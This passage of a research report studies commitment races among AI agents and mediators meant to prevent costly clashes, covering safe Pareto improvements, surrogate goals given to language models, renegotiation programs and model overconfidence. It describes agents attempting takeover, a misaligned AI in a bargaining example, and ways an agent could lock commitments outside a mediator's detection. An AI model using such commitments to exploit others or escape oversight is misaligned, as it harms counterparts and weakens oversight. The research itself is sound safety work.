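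A mediator that publishes one of the solutions prevents this clash if both agents accept its choice. But A gains 17 units if the mediator picks Kalai–Smorodinsky, and B gains 17 if it picks Nash, so they would argue over which one it should pick. B could also get 50 under Kalai–Smorodinsky by convincing the mediator that it can use all 100 units. Both solutions also depend on the conflict payoffs. If A would keep 20 units in a clash and B nothing, the Nash solution gives A 60 instead of 50, so A has a reason to improve its own conflict payoff.

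### Why a cheaper clash can be worse

The mediator might avoid the question of fairness by only reducing the damage from a clash. Suppose that it saves half the prize and pays each agent 25 instead of 0. The possible demands are again 60 and 40, and each agent demands 60 a fifth of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium from the section on sealed commitments. They clash 4 percent of the time, so the payment raises each agent's average payoff from 48 to 49. With demands of 80 and 20, they clash 36 percent of the time, and the average rises from 32 to 41.

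These gains assume that the agents don't change their demands, but demanding high is less risky when a clash pays 25 instead of 0. If a clash pays each agent *c* and the high demand is *h*, each agent demands high with probability (*h* − 50)/(50 − *c*) in the mixed equilibrium. This probability rises with *c* until *c* reaches what an agent would get by giving way, and from there on both always demand high.

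| Payoff from a clash | Chance that each agent demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Average payoff | Average payoff if demands had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 | 48 |
| 10 | 25% | 6% | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| 25 | 40% | 16% | 46 | 49 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 40 | 49.6 |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 50 | 50 |

Giving each agent 25 units after a clash leaves both 2 units worse off on average than giving them nothing, because clashes become four times as common. The loss is larger with demands of 80 and 20. An agent that gives way gets only 20, less than the 25 from a clash, so both agents always demand 80 and their average payoff falls from 32 to 25. Real agents may not adjust this precisely, but a designer who makes clashes less harmful should expect some increase in demands.

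### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. It usually works by making clashes less harmful while the agents keep bargaining as if nothing had changed.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. If both send an army to claim it, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. Each country leaves the decision to a commission, and neither country can predict what the commissions will do.

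The countries can agree to give their commissions new instructions. A commission may now send only the country's leader to claim the desert, without an army. If both leaders claim it, the commissions must treat the result as if it were as bad as a war, worth −3, although it is harmless and each country actually gets 1. The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should claim and yield in the same cases, but the leaders will argue where there would have been a war. Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones, because a country with an army could invade one without.

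The argument depends on two assumptions: the commissions ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Nobody has to estimate the chance of war or agree on a fair division. An agent that expects to win 60 would reject a coin flip, which is worth only 50, but it loses nothing by accepting a change that affects only clashes. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) points out that a designer can sometimes use the same reasoning to rank two mechanisms without predicting which equilibrium the agents will play.

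A and B could each send the mediator a negotiator that values a clash at 0, while the mediator actually gives A and B 25 each when demands clash. The negotiators would still demand 60 of the 100 units a fifth of the time, and A and B would average 49 each. If the negotiators cared about the 25, A and B would average 46. The benefit therefore depends on what the negotiators care about, which the other side may find hard to verify.

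### Surrogate goals

An agent can also protect itself from threats even if the other side doesn't change its own instructions. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent withdraws from a market. Bob can give the agent a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from what Bob cares about. For example, the agent could care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

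Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money. She also needs a reason to switch threats, since the two work equally well. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so Alice can get the same concession with a slightly cheaper threat.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models this surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in equally often to both. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best, while explaining the goal in a single prompt worked poorly.

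A three-step method came close. One prompt detects a threat to burn money, and a second rewrites it as an ordinary threat. A third, in a fresh context, asks the model to respond to the rewritten version, so the model decides without knowing that the real threat is harmless.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for fine-tuned models. The tests used old models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the right response is less clear when a target can also take countermeasures, such as running positive adverts.

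A mediator could use the fresh context too, running each agent's negotiator in a setting that describes a clash as worth 0. But agent A would know the published rule and could build a greedier negotiator before handing it over.

### Programs that renegotiate

An agent can add a clause to its bargaining program for when demands clash, instead of changing its goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds such a clause to the earlier example, in which two agents bargain over the values of a successor AI through programs on a central server, and a clash ends with a doomsday device. Each program makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash, it proposes that both agents try to take over without doomsday devices. The proposals match, so the agents still fight, but less destructively. In another version, the agents simulate a war and honour its result.

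A renegotiation program, as defined by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, works like this:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its original strategy.
2. If the other does renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement.
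4. Otherwise they follow their original strategies.

A drops its demand only if B's program also renegotiates, and only for an outcome that is at least as good for both. B therefore can't exploit A by leaving renegotiation out of its own program, as it could with the escape clause described at the start of the report.

The agents may still want different improvements. If A proposes replacing a clash with a 60–40 division and B proposes a 40–60 one, the proposals don't match and both get 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement selection problem. They point out that an agent can benefit without solving it, by accepting whichever improvement the other demands.

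DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list the outcomes it would accept, and this list may depend on the other program's list. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. They prove that, under certain conditions, each agent prefers a program that secures at least the worst payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. With demands of 60 and 40, that payoff is 40 for each agent.

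The guarantee is no higher because a more generous fallback would reward B for holding out. If A were willing to accept an outcome that gave B 45 after a clash, B would do better to clash than to give way and take 40. The guarantee also depends on which divisions are possible. It is only 20 with demands of 80 and 20, and it would be 0 if the agents could agree on any division. A guarantee of 0 helps only if a clash is worse than getting nothing, as a war would be.

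A mediator can simplify all this by publishing a single fallback, so that the agents don't have to find matching proposals.

### When agents would agree to renegotiate

A safe Pareto improvement helps everyone once everyone has adopted it, but each agent still has to want to adopt it. The proofs by DiGiovanni and colleagues need the following conditions:

- The agents can read each other's programs exactly, including how each program would have responded to a different opponent.
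- They choose their programs independently of each other, as they would under sealed submission.
- Each is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the two programs fail to agree on an improvement, B's program must treat A's exactly as it would have treated A's original strategy.
- If renegotiating makes no difference to an agent's expected payoff, the agent chooses to renegotiate.

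To guarantee the minimum payoff, A must also be certain that adding the fallback to its list won't lead B to accept less favourable outcomes.

B might not punish A for offering the fallback, because A can withhold it from opponents that bargain harder in response. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two objections. First, B may know only roughly what A is like, so an agent that refuses to renegotiate might make higher demands of every agent that is willing to. Second, the published algorithm doesn't make the fallback conditional in this way, so an opponent has little to lose by pressing for more. The Center's researchers expect a conditional offer to fix this but have yet to confirm it formally.

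### Keeping demands from rising

Even if each agent has good reason to accept a less harmful outcome when their demands clash, expecting that outcome may lead both to demand more. The agenda compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It considers two tests an agent might apply before agreeing to such an outcome.

Participation independence means that A makes the same demands it would have made if B had refused the improvement. Foreknowledge independence means that A makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that B would refuse.

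The mediator that pays 25 after a clash satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Suppose that A and B both expect the payment and choose their demands at the same time. Each demands 60 with probability 0.4, and would have done so even if the other had refused the payment, because it couldn't have known about the refusal. But if A had known that B would refuse, it would have demanded 60 with probability only 0.2. B can't lower A's demands by refusing, so B accepts, and A accepts for the same reason. Each gets 46 on average, but would have got 48 without the payment.

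Foreknowledge independence rules this out. It also protects agents that never use the mediator, since A would demand no more of them than before. The agenda leaves open whether agents will insist on foreknowledge independence.

Appointing negotiators before setting demands may help. If A gives its negotiator a surrogate goal and then lets it set the demands, the demands come from an agent that still has something to lose from a clash. If A sets the demands first, it knows that a clash won't hurt much. A mediator could therefore ask for negotiators before anyone has fixed a demand, although an agent that has already made a careless commitment may be unable to comply.

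### Promises that others can check afterwards

Showing what a negotiator cares about requires examining closely how it makes decisions, which may be impossible when the decision-makers are people. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises whose breach others could detect afterwards. A court or a mediator could enforce such promises.

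One kind of promise rules out certain actions. In another, the agents credibly reveal what they would do by default and promise to act on that information. For example, A and B would show that each was going to demand 60, then do something less wasteful instead. This always works if there is a wasteful outcome to replace, but the agents must prove that they would have made the same demands without the promise.

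The third kind uses a token game, in which the players write down moves that have no effect in themselves. Before playing, they promise what they will really do after each combination of moves. In one example, two countries dispute a sea passage, and each can press its claim with a navy or a diplomatic announcement.

| | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
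| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2. The paper gives −5.5 for two navies, but its formula gives −4, which the countries can reach by flipping a coin between the two-navy outcome and the one where both announce. The countries can improve on 5 and 0 because some outcomes that neither would reach alone have a higher total, and they can use a lottery to choose among them. This scaling doesn't change how a player's options compare, so players who know exactly what they could gain still have no reason to be more aggressive.

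This doesn't work for the 100 units. Both 60–40 and 40–60 use up the whole prize, so any change to those payoffs that helped one agent would hurt the other. A's payoffs of 60 and 40 must therefore stay the same. Multiplying by one number and adding another can leave two different payoffs unchanged only if it changes nothing, so a clash still yields 0.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds promises to destroy money, to pay each other, and to trade with an outsider. In experiments on randomly generated games, these additions made safe Pareto improvements larger and more frequent. The first two fail on the 100 units for the same reason as before, but trading with an outsider can work in almost any game where the total payoff varies.

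For example, the mediator could sell an outsider the right to receive all 100 units if the demands clash. If the outsider expects a clash 4 percent of the time, that right is worth 4 units. A and B each get 2 units in advance, whether or not they clash. This raises all their payoffs by 2, so it gives them no new reason to demand 60, and their average rises from 48 to 50. With demands of 80 and 20, the right is worth 36 units, and the average rises from 32 to 50.

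The outsider would profit from a clash and might try to provoke one. A and B could also cheat the outsider by selling the right and then secretly agreeing to demand 40 each. An outsider that suspects this will pay less, but even a price of 2 units would leave A and B each one unit better off without changing what either gains by demanding more.

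## Why an agent might refuse the mediator

A mediator can help only the agents that use it, and some agents have reasons to refuse it. An agent may expect to win the race, fear that using the mediator would make it look ready to give way, or distrust whoever runs the mediator. It may also have deliberately cut itself off from information about the other side. Agents that want a mediator may still race over which one to use.

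### Expecting to win the race

An agent may refuse a fair mediator if it expects to win the race to commit. Suppose the mediator offers to flip a fair coin between 60–40 and 40–60, worth 50 to each agent. If A and B stay outside, their demands clash with probability *c* and both get 0. Otherwise, whichever locks in its demand first gets 60 and the other gets 40. If A thinks it would lock in first with probability *p*, it expects (1 − *c*)(40 + 20*p*) from the race. At *p* = 0.9, that is 58 with no risk of a clash, so A prefers the mediator only if it puts the risk above about 14 percent. If the splits are 80–20 and 20–80 instead, the mediator's offer is still worth 50, but A expects (1 − *c*)(20 + 60*p*) from the race. At the same *p*, the risk must then exceed about 32 percent.

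| A's chance of locking first | Clash risk at which A joins (60 and 40) | Clash risk at which A joins (80 and 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any | Any |
| 60% | 4% | 11% |
| 70% | 7% | 19% |
| 80% | 11% | 26% |
| 90% | 14% | 32% |
| 100% | 17% | 38% |

A also has less reason to join the mediator if a clash would hurt it less. If A would keep 30 units in a clash instead of nothing, then at *p* = 0.9 it stays outside until the risk reaches 29 percent.

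If both agents refuse the mediator, at least one of them is making a mistake. When their demands don't clash, exactly one agent is first and the two share 100 units. If *c* is the chance of a clash, the race is therefore worth 100(1 − *c*) to the pair, which is less than the 100 that the mediator shares out. Suppose each agent thinks it has an 80 percent chance of being first and puts the risk of a clash at 5 percent. Each expects 53.2 units from racing and refuses the mediator, but they will average only 47.5 each even if the 5 percent is accurate.

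Language models show this kind of mutual overconfidence. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates among ten models, which privately rated their chance of winning after each of three speeches. Their opening confidence, before they saw any opposing argument, averaged 72.9 percent. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides ended up above 75 percent. Two agents with that opening confidence would both refuse the fair coin unless they put the risk of a clash above 8 percent, or above 22 percent with demands of 80 and 20.

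Winning a debate differs from committing first, and the models tested date from early 2025 or before. But *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found overconfidence in agents doing multi-step tasks. The agents judged the chance of success less accurately after seeing a proposed solution than before any attempt.

Telling agents the odds can reduce their overconfidence. When Prasad and Nguyen told models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, opening confidence fell to 50 percent, though it rose to 57 percent by the end. A mediator could likewise publish how often agents of each kind have locked first. Experience also helps some models. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), many models failed to learn from their successes and failures within a session, but Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident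 and made better decisions about which tasks to attempt.

An agent should also become less confident that it will be first when it learns that the other side has refused, because the refusal suggests that the other side expects to be first too. A mediator could ask each agent privately, announce when both have refused, and ask again. The drawback is that if A refuses and hears no announcement, it can infer that B was willing to join.

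Sometimes the faster agent's confidence is justified. If A really would be first nine times in ten and the risk of a clash is 5 percent, the race is worth 55.1 to A and 39.9 to B. A should refuse a fair coin, which would give it 50, but a coin that favours A four times in five gives A 56 and B 44, so both should join. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026) acknowledge that a party favoured without mediation may lose under it, and suggest that a designer could require mediation to leave everyone better off. The weighted coin meets that requirement, but it rewards speed. The agents also have to agree on the odds. If each thinks it would be first 80 percent of the time, with the same 5 percent risk of a clash, each wants at least 53.2, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both.

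### The penalty for looking first

A mediator might simply keep an open register in which agents A and B each record their locked bargaining program. B could then avoid a clash by reading A's program before choosing its own. As DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), B might still refuse to look, because A's program can demand more from any agent that read the register before locking its own. A might do this because an agent that reads first probably wants to adapt to what it finds, and an agent that wants to adapt will probably concede.

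Suppose B thinks that A's program demands 60 one time in five and 40 otherwise. If the demand doesn't depend on whether B has looked, B does best to look, because it can then take 60 when A demands 40 and 40 when A demands 60, for an average of 56. But if the program demands 60 from everyone who has looked, B always gets 40 when it looks.

| B's choice | B's average if A's program ignores looking | B's average if A's program penalises looking |
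|---|---|---|
| Looks, then locks the best reply | 56 | 40 |
| Locks 40 without looking | 48 | 48 |
| Locks 60 without looking | 48 | 48 |

The clause is attractive to A because, against a B that looks, A averages 44 without it and gets 60 with it. Against a B that doesn't look, the clause changes nothing. DiGiovanni points out that if A can't write such a clause, it can watch the register and lock in a high demand as soon as B reads an entry. The escape clause described at the start of the report, which lowers an agent's demand after a clash, invites the same penalty. DiGiovanni does not conclude that clashes are inevitable, since B's choice depends on its values, its tolerance for risk and how well it expects to do in a fight.

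Agreeing to a procedure can put an agent at the same disadvantage as reading a register. DiGiovanni's 2023 post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* considers a scheme of Yudkowsky's in which two agents that disagree make successive counteroffers. Each new offer is worse for the agent making it and very slightly worse for the other, so neither gains by starting high, and they eventually meet at a deal that is wasteful but better than a fight. In the post's example, a misaligned AI called Clippy declines to take part because it is confident that its opponent, Friendly, will back down anyway, and it doesn't mind a fight very much. It also expects Friendly to demand more once both know that the worst outcome has been ruled out.

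Friendly could promise participation independence, meaning that Clippy's joining wouldn't raise Friendly's demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused. A mediator that offers to soften clashes can make this easier by collecting each agent's demand together with its yes or no to the offer, and telling neither what the other chose until both demands are locked. Friendly then can't raise its demand after learning that Clippy said yes, although it may still demand more because it expects a yes.

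Hiding who has read the register doesn't solve the problem. A's clause could no longer depend on whether B had read the register, but B could read A's entry in secret and take 60 whenever it showed 40. A would therefore register a demand for 60 or not register. Mediators that keep commitments sealed do better, because agents can't read each other's commitments.

| Mediator | What A learns when B uses it | Whether A gains by demanding more |
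|---|---|---|
| Open register | B read A's entry before locking | Yes, if B looked in order to adapt |
| Boomerang | Who published first, and that B can still withdraw | Yes, if A published first, because the protocol expects B to give way |
| Sealed submission | B has joined, but not what it demands | Only if joining suggests that B is likely to demand 40 |
| Delegation to a published rule | How the rule will act for B | Only if the rule yields to agents that stay outside |

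Joining can be a faint sign of weakness even when the seals hold. Agents that expect to be first tend to refuse, so an agent that joins is more likely to have expected to come second. If B's joining makes A think there is a 10 percent chance, rather than 20 percent, that B will demand 60, A should demand 60 itself, and B may reason the same way about A. A coin flip with delegation avoids this because neither agent chooses a demand. The signal also fades if nearly all agents use the mediator routinely.

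### Closing the channel

An agent may refuse a mediator just to avoid learning what the other agent has committed to. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) divides bargaining into two phases, the second of which begins once each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. In the first phase, an agent can commit to limits on its program, spend time thinking or building new abilities, and open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments. A server that both agents trust is one such channel.

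Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will. In the meantime, B might lock in a demand that clashes with that program. B has a reason to do so only if it expects A to find out and give way. If, until it can commit, A closes the channel through which it would find out, and shows B that it has done so, B loses that reason.

Closing the channel works only if B knows that A has closed it. Otherwise B may lock in 60 anyway, and A will find out too late. DiGiovanni notes that B might close its own channel for the same reason. Each agent would then choose without seeing the other's choice, as under sealed submission, but without the coin flip, the limit on extreme demands or the settlement rule that a mediator could add.

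A designer can make the mediator safer to listen to. The mediator could send only its rules, its deadline and confirmation that both agents have joined, and leave out any proof that someone has locked in a demand elsewhere. An agent could then keep that channel open while closing the others. If the mediator can also hold A's program and run it exactly as submitted, it gives A the ability to commit that A lacks, so A can commit sooner and spend less time with its channels closed.

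An agent can commit to some things now and leave other choices for later. DiGiovanni's examples of such partial commitments include handing later decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, and writing strong norms of impartiality into a document that governs a model's behaviour and that others can audit. An agent could likewise commit early to using some mediator that treats both sides alike, and decide later which one.

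### When moving second does no harm

The last two reasons for refusing can be oversimplified into a rule that an agent should never let its choice depend on the other's, because whoever moves second gets exploited. DiGiovanni warns against relying on this heuristic. Anyone who applies it must say, in each case, which action by the other side would leave the agent worse off and why the other side would take it. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice has committed to a safe Pareto improvement if Bob's program meets certain conditions. Bob, who has stayed blind to all her choices, might decide to ignore every such offer because responding would mean moving second. That argument isn't enough, because it doesn't explain why learning of this particular offer would make Bob worse off.

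The same test applies to a mediator's invitation. Suppose the mediator offers B a fair coin flip that takes effect only if both agents accept. B learns nothing about a locked demand by reading the offer, and can still decline and lock 60. Reading it could hurt B only if A demands more from agents that open invitations, and A has little reason to do that unless such agents tend to give in.

If the message reports that A has already delegated to a mediator that always fights for a lone client, B is moving second, but its best reply is still to join, which gives it 50. Once A has delegated, refusing to read the message can only hurt B. Before then, a reputation for never reading messages might discourage A from delegating and leave B a chance at 60. B has to weigh that chance against the risk that A delegates anyway.

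DiGiovanni makes a similar point about bargaining power, a useful shorthand that can mislead. Safe Pareto improvements can make conflict less damaging without weakening the agents that adopt them, although the shorthand implies that any such step must weaken whoever takes it. Future AI agents may still act on crude heuristics, since people and current models find some of them intuitive, though DiGiovanni finds it hard to say how strong that evidence is. Agents that rely on such heuristics might refuse a mediator even when they have nothing to fear from it.

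### Distrust of the mediator

An agent may accept the case for mediation but not trust the proposed mediator. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that mediators may act strategically. It cites a 2020 result by Akbarpour and Li that many standard auction designs are unworkable when a rational auctioneer can exploit what it learns and nothing else binds it.

*Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent* (2018) shows how a mediator that holds a hidden minimum price, and reveals it only after the buyer bids, could cheat for either side. If it colludes with the buyer, it leaks the minimum beforehand, and the buyer wins by bidding slightly above it without revealing what the object is worth to them. If it colludes with the seller, it waits for the bid and then announces a false minimum just below the bid. The paper also describes a mechanism that needs no mediator, in which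 a public formula turns the bid into a probability of sale. The drawback is that the buyer has to solve a hard problem to find the best bid.

How much distrust an agent can tolerate depends on what it expects from the race. If A thinks there is a chance *r* that the mediator has rigged the coin for B, joining is worth 50 − 10*r* with demands of 60 and 40, and 50 − 30*r* with demands of 80 and 20. If A expects to be first half the time and puts the risk of a clash at 10 percent, the race is worth 45 in either case. A should then join the 60/40 mediator unless it thinks the coin is more likely rigged than not, but it should refuse the 80/20 mediator if it puts the chance of rigging above one in six. An agent that is sure to come second should join even if it is certain that the coin is rigged, as long as the race carries some risk of a clash, because the smaller share is the most it could get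 in the race.

Proof that the mediator follows its rules therefore matters most when the stakes are high and the agents are evenly matched. Providing that proof is part of designing the mediator's safeguards.

### Racing over which mediator to use

Suppose A and B both prefer mediation to racing, but two mediators are available. Mediator X flips a weighted coin that gives A the 60 and B the 40 three times in four, so A averages 55 and B averages 45. Mediator Y favours B by the same amount. If the agents can't agree on a mediator, they race, and each expects 40, given a 20 percent risk of a clash and an even chance of being first. Each agent can insist on its favourite or accept either. If both accept either, a fair coin picks the mediator.

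| | B insists on Y | B accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on X** | 40, 40 | 55, 45 |
| **A accepts either** | 45, 55 | 50, 50 |

This game has the same form as the original one. An agent gains by committing to insist before the other does, and the other would rather give way than fall back on the race. If both commit before either finds out, they end up without a mediator, though both wanted one. The agents may even be bolder than before, because failing to agree on a mediator is less harmful than a clash. In the original game, demanding 60 was worthwhile only if the other agent was less than 20 percent likely to demand 60 too. Here, insisting is worthwhile as long as the other agent is less than 50 percent likely to insist.

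Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a similar dispute over how two companies' negotiating agents should communicate. One company has a powerful model and prefers ordinary language, while the other pays heavily for processing text and prefers a structured format. If the agents use the same format, the company that prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3. A mismatch gives each −2. In the mixed equilibrium, they mismatch slightly more than half the time, and their expected combined payoff is 11/6, compared with 8 when they use the same format.

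In that example, the companies can choose only one format or the other, so they also mismatch when each picks the other's favourite. If A and B could register only with X or only with Y, they could mismatch in the same way, and each would average 43.75 in the mixed equilibrium. Letting them register as willing to use either raises that average to 47.5. A mediator should therefore accept clients who are also registered with its rivals.

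Agents may also disagree about which settlement rule a single mediator should use. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that independently developed systems could use different decision rules for bargaining problems, sometimes without anyone having explicitly chosen them. One rule might select the outcome with the greatest total payoff, and another a more equal outcome. Each agent might then accept a mediator only if it applied that agent's own rule.

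An agent could also vow early never to use a mediator, which resembles what Knight Lee calls becoming a rock with an ultimatum. One reply to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that refusing a rock's demands punishes the agent's earlier decision to become one. If most rocks turn out to have been agents that wanted an unfair share, others will come to suspect all rocks and refuse them. A vow against mediation might provoke the same suspicion, but that deters only agents that think about it before they vow.

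An agent may refuse a mediator because of a commitment its developers gave it by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the humans who could approve, the AI would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. A blanket rule against handing decisions to outside systems could likewise exclude a mediator without anyone intending it. Developers would prevent this by writing a short exception beforehand.

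### Whether the races get smaller

A race over mediators could lead to a race over how to choose between mediators, and so on. Whether this matters depends on what is at stake at each level. Let *L* be each agent's average loss, compared with an even split, from falling back on the race below, and let *g* be its gain from using its favourite mediator instead of an even-handed one. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent insists on its favourite with probability *g*/*L* and loses *g*²/*L* on average. In the example above, *L* is 10 and *g* is 5, so each insists half the time and loses 2.5 on average.

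If the two sides disagree about how to choose between the mediators, and each values its preferred method 1 unit more than the alternative, the loss falls to 1²/2.5, or 0.4. But if *g* is as large as *L*, both always insist and the extra level does not reduce the loss. Extra levels help only when the rival proposals differ in value by less than the loss from failing to agree. A designer can keep these differences small by discouraging mediators that strongly favour one side.

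An obvious default can end a dispute over which mediator to use. If both agents expect everyone to use mediator X, B does better to accept X than to insist on Y, even though X favours A. But the default's creators could design it to give themselves a lasting advantage, and agents that foresee this have a reason to race to create it. An even-handed default weakens that incentive, although agents may disagree about what is even-handed.

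Agents that don't yet know who will be strong have the least reason to dispute the terms. When *p* is one half, any risk of a clash makes a fair coin flip better for an agent than the race. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future where powers like the US and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which would otherwise dominate. Enforcement would rely partly on AI-enabled commitments and third parties. But both sides have to be uncertain. If each believes it will probably come out ahead, as the debating models did, they will again refuse the mediator.

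Third parties can also insist on a mediator. A marketplace might admit only agents that agree to settle disputes through the marketplace's mediator. If A would commit first nine times in ten, with a 5 percent risk of a clash, it must stand to lose just over 5 units from exclusion before it accepts a mediator that flips a fair coin. With demands of 80 and 20, it must stand to lose just over 20.

Madmon and Tennenholtz estimated what a platform could achieve by influencing which of 13 language models two parties choose to bargain for them. They calculated the parties' equilibrium choices from average payoffs in simulated negotiations. Limiting the choice to most of Google's Gemini models raised the combined payoff by about 11 percent, but also allowing one outdated Gemini model created a new equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers paid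 only if both parties complied, raised the combined payoff by about 30 percent, and the vouchers cost about 10 percent of the original payoff. A platform that insists on particular options helps only if it chooses them well, and agents with a stake in the choice will try to influence it.

Promised payments can also settle the choice, as in Tennenholtz's example of the fast and slow services. In the dispute over formats, Madmon and Tennenholtz have the mediator promise 8 to whichever company uses ordinary language while the other uses the structured format. Both companies then use ordinary language, so the mediator pays nothing. But the company that preferred the structured format gets 3 instead of 5, so it may object to this mediator. If a fair coin chose the format, each company would get 4 on average.

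The hardest case is an agent that vowed early on to refuse mediators. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless on first learning of the idea, and later being glad that the resolution wasn't binding. An AI agent's vow might be binding. Under the policy in *Open-minded updatelessness*, an agent that swore off mediators before it knew that sealed ones were possible could reverse its decision, provided that it had adopted the policy before making the vow.

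### Whether capable agents would settle on one procedure

These races would matter less if capable agents reliably settled on the same procedure for choosing a mediator, or for bargaining in general. One reason to expect this is that agents can learn about each other from past behaviour, and formal results show that such learning can lead to equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that it is unclear how A should extrapolate from B's past behaviour to a dispute like this one, because B's earlier decisions depended on beliefs that B has since revised, and the stakes were probably lower.

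The penalty for looking first adds to the difficulty by giving A a reason not to learn more before locking. DiGiovanni knows of no standard justification for predicting equilibrium that explicitly accounts for this incentive.

Defenders of a shared procedure also argue that a rational agent can predict other rational agents by examining its own reasoning. DiGiovanni thinks rational agents will more likely fall into several clusters and accurately predict only members of their own. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that two agents that endorse the same theory of rational choice may still model a dispute differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

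Current models seem to fall into clusters. *When Agents Lie* also put different models into the same games and found that some treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Ten rounds gave the models little time to converge, but agents in a high-stakes dispute may get only one round.

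A mediator requires less agreement between agents than a shared bargaining procedure. A and B can reason differently and still both see that 50 is more than they expect from a race. But both must know about the mediator before they commit to anything, and each must believe that the other might use it.

DiGiovanni recommends treating each agent as an individual deciding under uncertainty, and asking what it might plausibly believe about the others and why. The joining calculation follows this approach, since *p* and *c* are A's beliefs and may be wrong. The 2.5-unit figure for the race over mediators instead assumes that each agent insists exactly half the time and that the other expects this. If each agent believes the other has a 30 percent chance of insisting, it expects 50.5 from insisting and 48.5 from accepting either mediator. Both then insist, and each ends up with the 40 it expects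 from the original race.

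## Preventing outside commitments and keeping the mediator honest

Two agents can agree to use a mediator and still end up in a commitment race if one of them makes commitments outside it. The mediator may also betray them. A designer has to guard against both, but some measures against outside commitments make betrayal easier.

### Where an agent can commit without the mediator

An outside commitment helps A only if B learns of it in time, so B usually has some evidence of it. The mediator could pay B to pass that evidence on. Without payment, B has little reason to report A, since B has already settled for 40 and A may have threatened to punish any report. Some evidence wouldn't convince the mediator, either because A used a cryptographic proof designed to convince only B, or because B only predicted the commitment by studying how A works.

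An AI agent has at least four ways to make such a commitment. The ratings below are rough.

| What A does | Can the mediator detect it? | Can the mediator penalise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its own code or goals | Rarely, because it would have to compare A before and after | Poorly, because the change outlasts a fine |
| Deploys a successor that must follow fixed orders | Sometimes, if it can see what A launches or pays for | Fairly well, by fining A and turning the successor away |
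| Deploys a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that nobody can alter | Usually, though it may not know who owns the contract | Partly, because it can fine A but can't cancel the contract |
| Stakes its reputation or money on a vow | Usually, if the vow is public | Partly, because it may mistake bluster for a binding vow |

Fines have to allow for the locks that the mediator misses. A successful lock that gets A 60 is worth 10 units more to A than a fair coin flip. If the mediator catches one lock in four, the fine must exceed 40 to deter A. With demands of 80 and 20, A gains 30 from a successful lock, so the fine must exceed 120, which is more than the whole prize. The mediator would have to collect a deposit of that size before A could join.

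Banning commitment devices altogether would take away a tool that agents also use to cooperate. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents in a game combining bargaining with navigation could cooperate better by writing their own enforceable contracts than by ordinary trading. A ban would also need someone to enforce it, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a group of agents has no natural central point of control.

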